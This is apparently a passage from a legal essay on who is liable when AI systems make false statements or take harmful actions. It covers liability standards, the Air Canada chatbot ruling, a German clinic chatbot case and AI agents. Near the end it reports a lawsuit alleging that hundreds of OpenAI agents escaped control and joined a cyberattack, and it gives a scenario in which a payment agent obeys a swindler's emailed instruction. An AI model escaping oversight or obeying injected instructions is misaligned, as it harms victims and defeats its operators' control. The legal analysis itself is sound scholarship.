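Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system's false statements cause, however careful it was. The best argument for this is that the company has the retrieved passages, the instructions and the test results, none of which the victim can see. It also earns money from the answers and can spread the cost of errors over millions of users. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a workaround when complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours examining how the person and the system worked together, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that interaction is unavailable.

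Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. They also worry that companies facing broad liability would build systems that produce only positive statements about people, or none at all. A parent who asked about a school's head teacher might then not learn of a conviction for abuse. In the United States, strict liability would also conflict with the Supreme Court's requirement that plaintiffs prove fault in many libel cases.

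A negligence standard for design asks whether the company took reasonable care in building and testing the system. Its advantage is that it bases fault on decisions people made. Although no employee chose the sentence about the Munich publisher, employees decided how many passages the system would retrieve and whether it would compare its answer with them. Henderson and colleagues favour a version of this standard under which a company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech. They suggest, for example, that companies should not rely on purely generative tools for search engines they present as identifying things on the internet. One risk is that the industry may set its own standard practices too low.

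Liability after notice most directly addresses the problem of knowledge. Once someone has complained, a person at the company can know about the sentence, and leaving it in place is fault in the ordinary sense. Henderson and colleagues would include a duty to act after notice of persistent errors, but they point out that there may be nothing to take down when the system writes a new answer to every question. People might also use unfounded complaints to suppress true statements.

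An invented example shows how the standards affect a company's decisions. Suppose a system makes ten false accusations a year, and each costs a firm €20,000. Automatically comparing answers with their sources would cost €50,000 a year and catch eight of the ten. The firms complain only after losing the money, and the company then corrects the answers promptly.

| Standard | Company's cost without the check | Company's cost with the check | Firms' loss if the company takes the cheaper course |
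|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €200,000 | €90,000 | €0 |
| Negligence in design | €160,000 | €50,000 | €40,000 |
| Liability after notice | €0 | €50,000 | €200,000 |

The negligence figure without the check covers only the eight accusations the check would have caught, because the other two would have happened anyway. Strict liability and negligence both give the company a reason to install the check, but they differ over who pays for the remaining errors. Liability after notice doesn't give the company that reason, so a duty to act on complaints is useful alongside a design standard but works poorly in place of one.

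### Rules that discourage care

The example assumes that checking never counts against the company, but it might if Henderson and colleagues are right that safety training can reduce a company's Section 230 immunity. American law would then favour systems that only quote, even if a generated answer would be more useful. Such a system might keep its immunity even when it copies a passage encouraging suicide. Copyright law has the opposite effect, because a company's fair use defence becomes weaker the more its system relies on a particular work by someone else.

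Correcting errors can also create evidence of fault. If a company retrains a model to stop it from making a certain kind of accusation, a plaintiff can use the retraining to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that never looks for errors leaves no such evidence. Henderson and colleagues therefore propose that good-faith efforts to remove false speech should not make a company liable if it otherwise wouldn't be. They find support in a lesser-known part of Section 230 that protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, though they doubt that it would cover every generative system.

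Their proposal is sensible, since libel law should not make it safer to stay ignorant than to check. But the material contribution test removes much of the problem, because courts then consider one claim at a time instead of classifying the whole system. The Munich ruling gives companies a stronger reason to prefer quotation, because the judges counted rewording against Google.

The Munich judges pointed out that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it, which is the best reply to the objection that liability is too great a burden on companies. This is a strong argument for responsibility for new claims but a much weaker one for repeated claims, because a false accusation that appears on a linked page will pass the comparison. The checking program also has to be accurate. The one that Agnoli and colleagues used often missed support that was there, so a company that deleted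 everything such a program rejected would remove many legitimate statements.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026), a security expert and a data scientist, argue that companies should take responsibility for what their AI systems say, whatever it costs them. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their inaccuracies, they note, and if using AI removed that liability, companies would have another reason to replace the writers. They accept that AI lawyers and doctors may become unprofitable as a result, writing, "We're OK with this outcome." They cite the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Their figure of 16,000 erroneous summaries a second is too high because it is calculated as if every Google search produced a summary.

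The comparison with human writers correctly shows whose statement a summary is, but it leaves out fault. An employer normally answers for a writer's negligence, so if the writer took reasonable care, the employer may owe no damages. A model cannot be careful or careless in this sense. A court could still use the comparison by asking whether a careful person with the same pages would have written the sentence. A careful writer would not have applied a law firm's warning about one business to a Munich publisher it never mentioned, but might well have repeated a plausible newspaper report that later turned out to be false.

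### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company that deploys a chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the answer led to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused a refund.

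Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The quoted words are Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though Schneier and Sanders attribute them to Air Canada.

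Rivers decided that the statement was Air Canada's, but he still asked whether the airline had been negligent. He held that it owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Someone who got the same wrong answer from a search engine would find it harder to show that the search company owed them a similar duty.

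Rivers gave little support for his finding of carelessness. He did not name anything Air Canada should have designed or tested differently, and the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He reasoned mainly that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. In practice this comes close to strict liability, which is reasonable for an airline's statements about its own fares, since it can easily check them, but would be much harsher for a summary of other people's web pages. The decision also came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

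### Another firm's model and the business's own documents

Responsibility is harder to divide when a business runs another firm's model over its own documents. The higher regional court in Hamm decided such a case in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had told a visitor that the two doctors who managed the clinic were specialists in plastic surgery, but neither was. The clinic said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and answers to common questions. Nobody disputed that these contained no false claim about the doctors' qualifications.

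The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The court held the clinic responsible anyway, because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it said. The clinic showed this control after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The filter presumably also stops the chatbot from describing other doctors at the clinic as specialists, as the clinic's advertising had done.

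The consumer group that sued wanted only an injunction and €260 for its warning letter, so the court did not have to divide the cost between the clinic and its contractor. A fair division would depend on where the error entered:

- If the clinic's own web page had called the doctors specialists, the clinic would be the source, and the firms behind the chatbot would have a good claim to be conduits.
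- If the page was correct but the search software retrieved only half of it, whoever built that software was best placed to prevent the error.
- If the model received the whole page and still invented a qualification, its developer was best placed to make such inventions rarer. But the clinic could have tried out the questions that patients were most likely to ask.

Patients should not have to work this out before they can complain. They can hold the clinic to what its chatbot told them, and the clinic can try to recover its losses from its suppliers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. The law does not deal with false statements, but the same principle would suit the clinic and its contractor.

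Dividing fault this way requires a record of the passages and instructions the model received. *Acting with AI* argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Rivers applied the same idea when Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. He accepted the figure of C$380 each way that Moffatt said an employee had given by phone.

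The website that supplied a page usually bears the least responsibility. It is responsible for what it published but not for what a summary adds, which is why the Munich judges thought victims of an invented claim could not sue the owners of the linked pages. Users bear more responsibility if they supplied the accusation themselves.

### From statements to actions

AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and payment services to carry out tasks, also combine other people's text. Suppose a bookshop tells an agent to pay a bill from Tarnwick Press. The agent finds an email from Tarnwick Publishing Services announcing a new bank account, confuses the two firms and sends the money to that account. The mistake is the same as in the false answer about the two firms, but now the bookshop has lost a payment.

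Disputes about harmful acts tend to focus on what people could foresee and control. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

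The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* nevertheless calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of any improperly gained money and make each defendant pay $2,500 for every violation of California's unfair competition law.

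An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It does not help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because each lab should expect a problem that every lab faces.

California's case rests on what OpenAI knew about its models in general, and the state does not need to prove that anyone at the company chose Hugging Face as a target. That kind of general knowledge may not be enough when a public figure sues for libel. Users of agents are in a different position from developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that the user cannot always foresee them. Users can more easily foresee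 the steps that a task obviously requires, and they will be able to foresee more as the typical failures of agents become better known.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, so a software manufacturer can be liable without fault if a defect causes death, injury, property damage or the loss of personal data files. Courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control. The directive does not cover damage to reputation alone, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

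Asking where a step came from is still useful when an agent acts. Neither the bookshop's instruction nor the email said to pay Tarnwick Press's bill into the other firm's account. The system added that step, so the operator cannot say that its agent only did as the bookshop asked. Attribution matters even more in contract law, where a court has to know whose order an agent has placed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an agent's order binds the company that deploys the agent if the agent is that company's instrument and acts within its scope.

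Authorship is a misleading guide to responsibility when an agent faithfully follows a harmful text. Suppose a swindler emails the bookshop, "Pay all bills from Tarnwick Press into this account," and the agent obeys. The agent has added nothing to the email, so by the test for claims the swindler is the source and the operator is a conduit. The swindler is certainly to blame, but the operator may be too, for offering an agent that takes orders from strangers. If the agent does add a step of its own, that doesn't show that anyone was at fault, since people use agents so that they don't have to spell out every step.

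### Holding the system itself responsible

A court could attribute a claim or an act to the AI system itself only if the law treated the system as a person that can owe duties and pay damages. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that in tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and libel, AI systems everywhere remain objects that cannot bear legal responsibility. Lawmakers could change this. In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, as Claims Journal reported. The firm, not the model it runs on, would be the legal person. Personhood would do little for victims unless the firm had money or insurance to pay damages.
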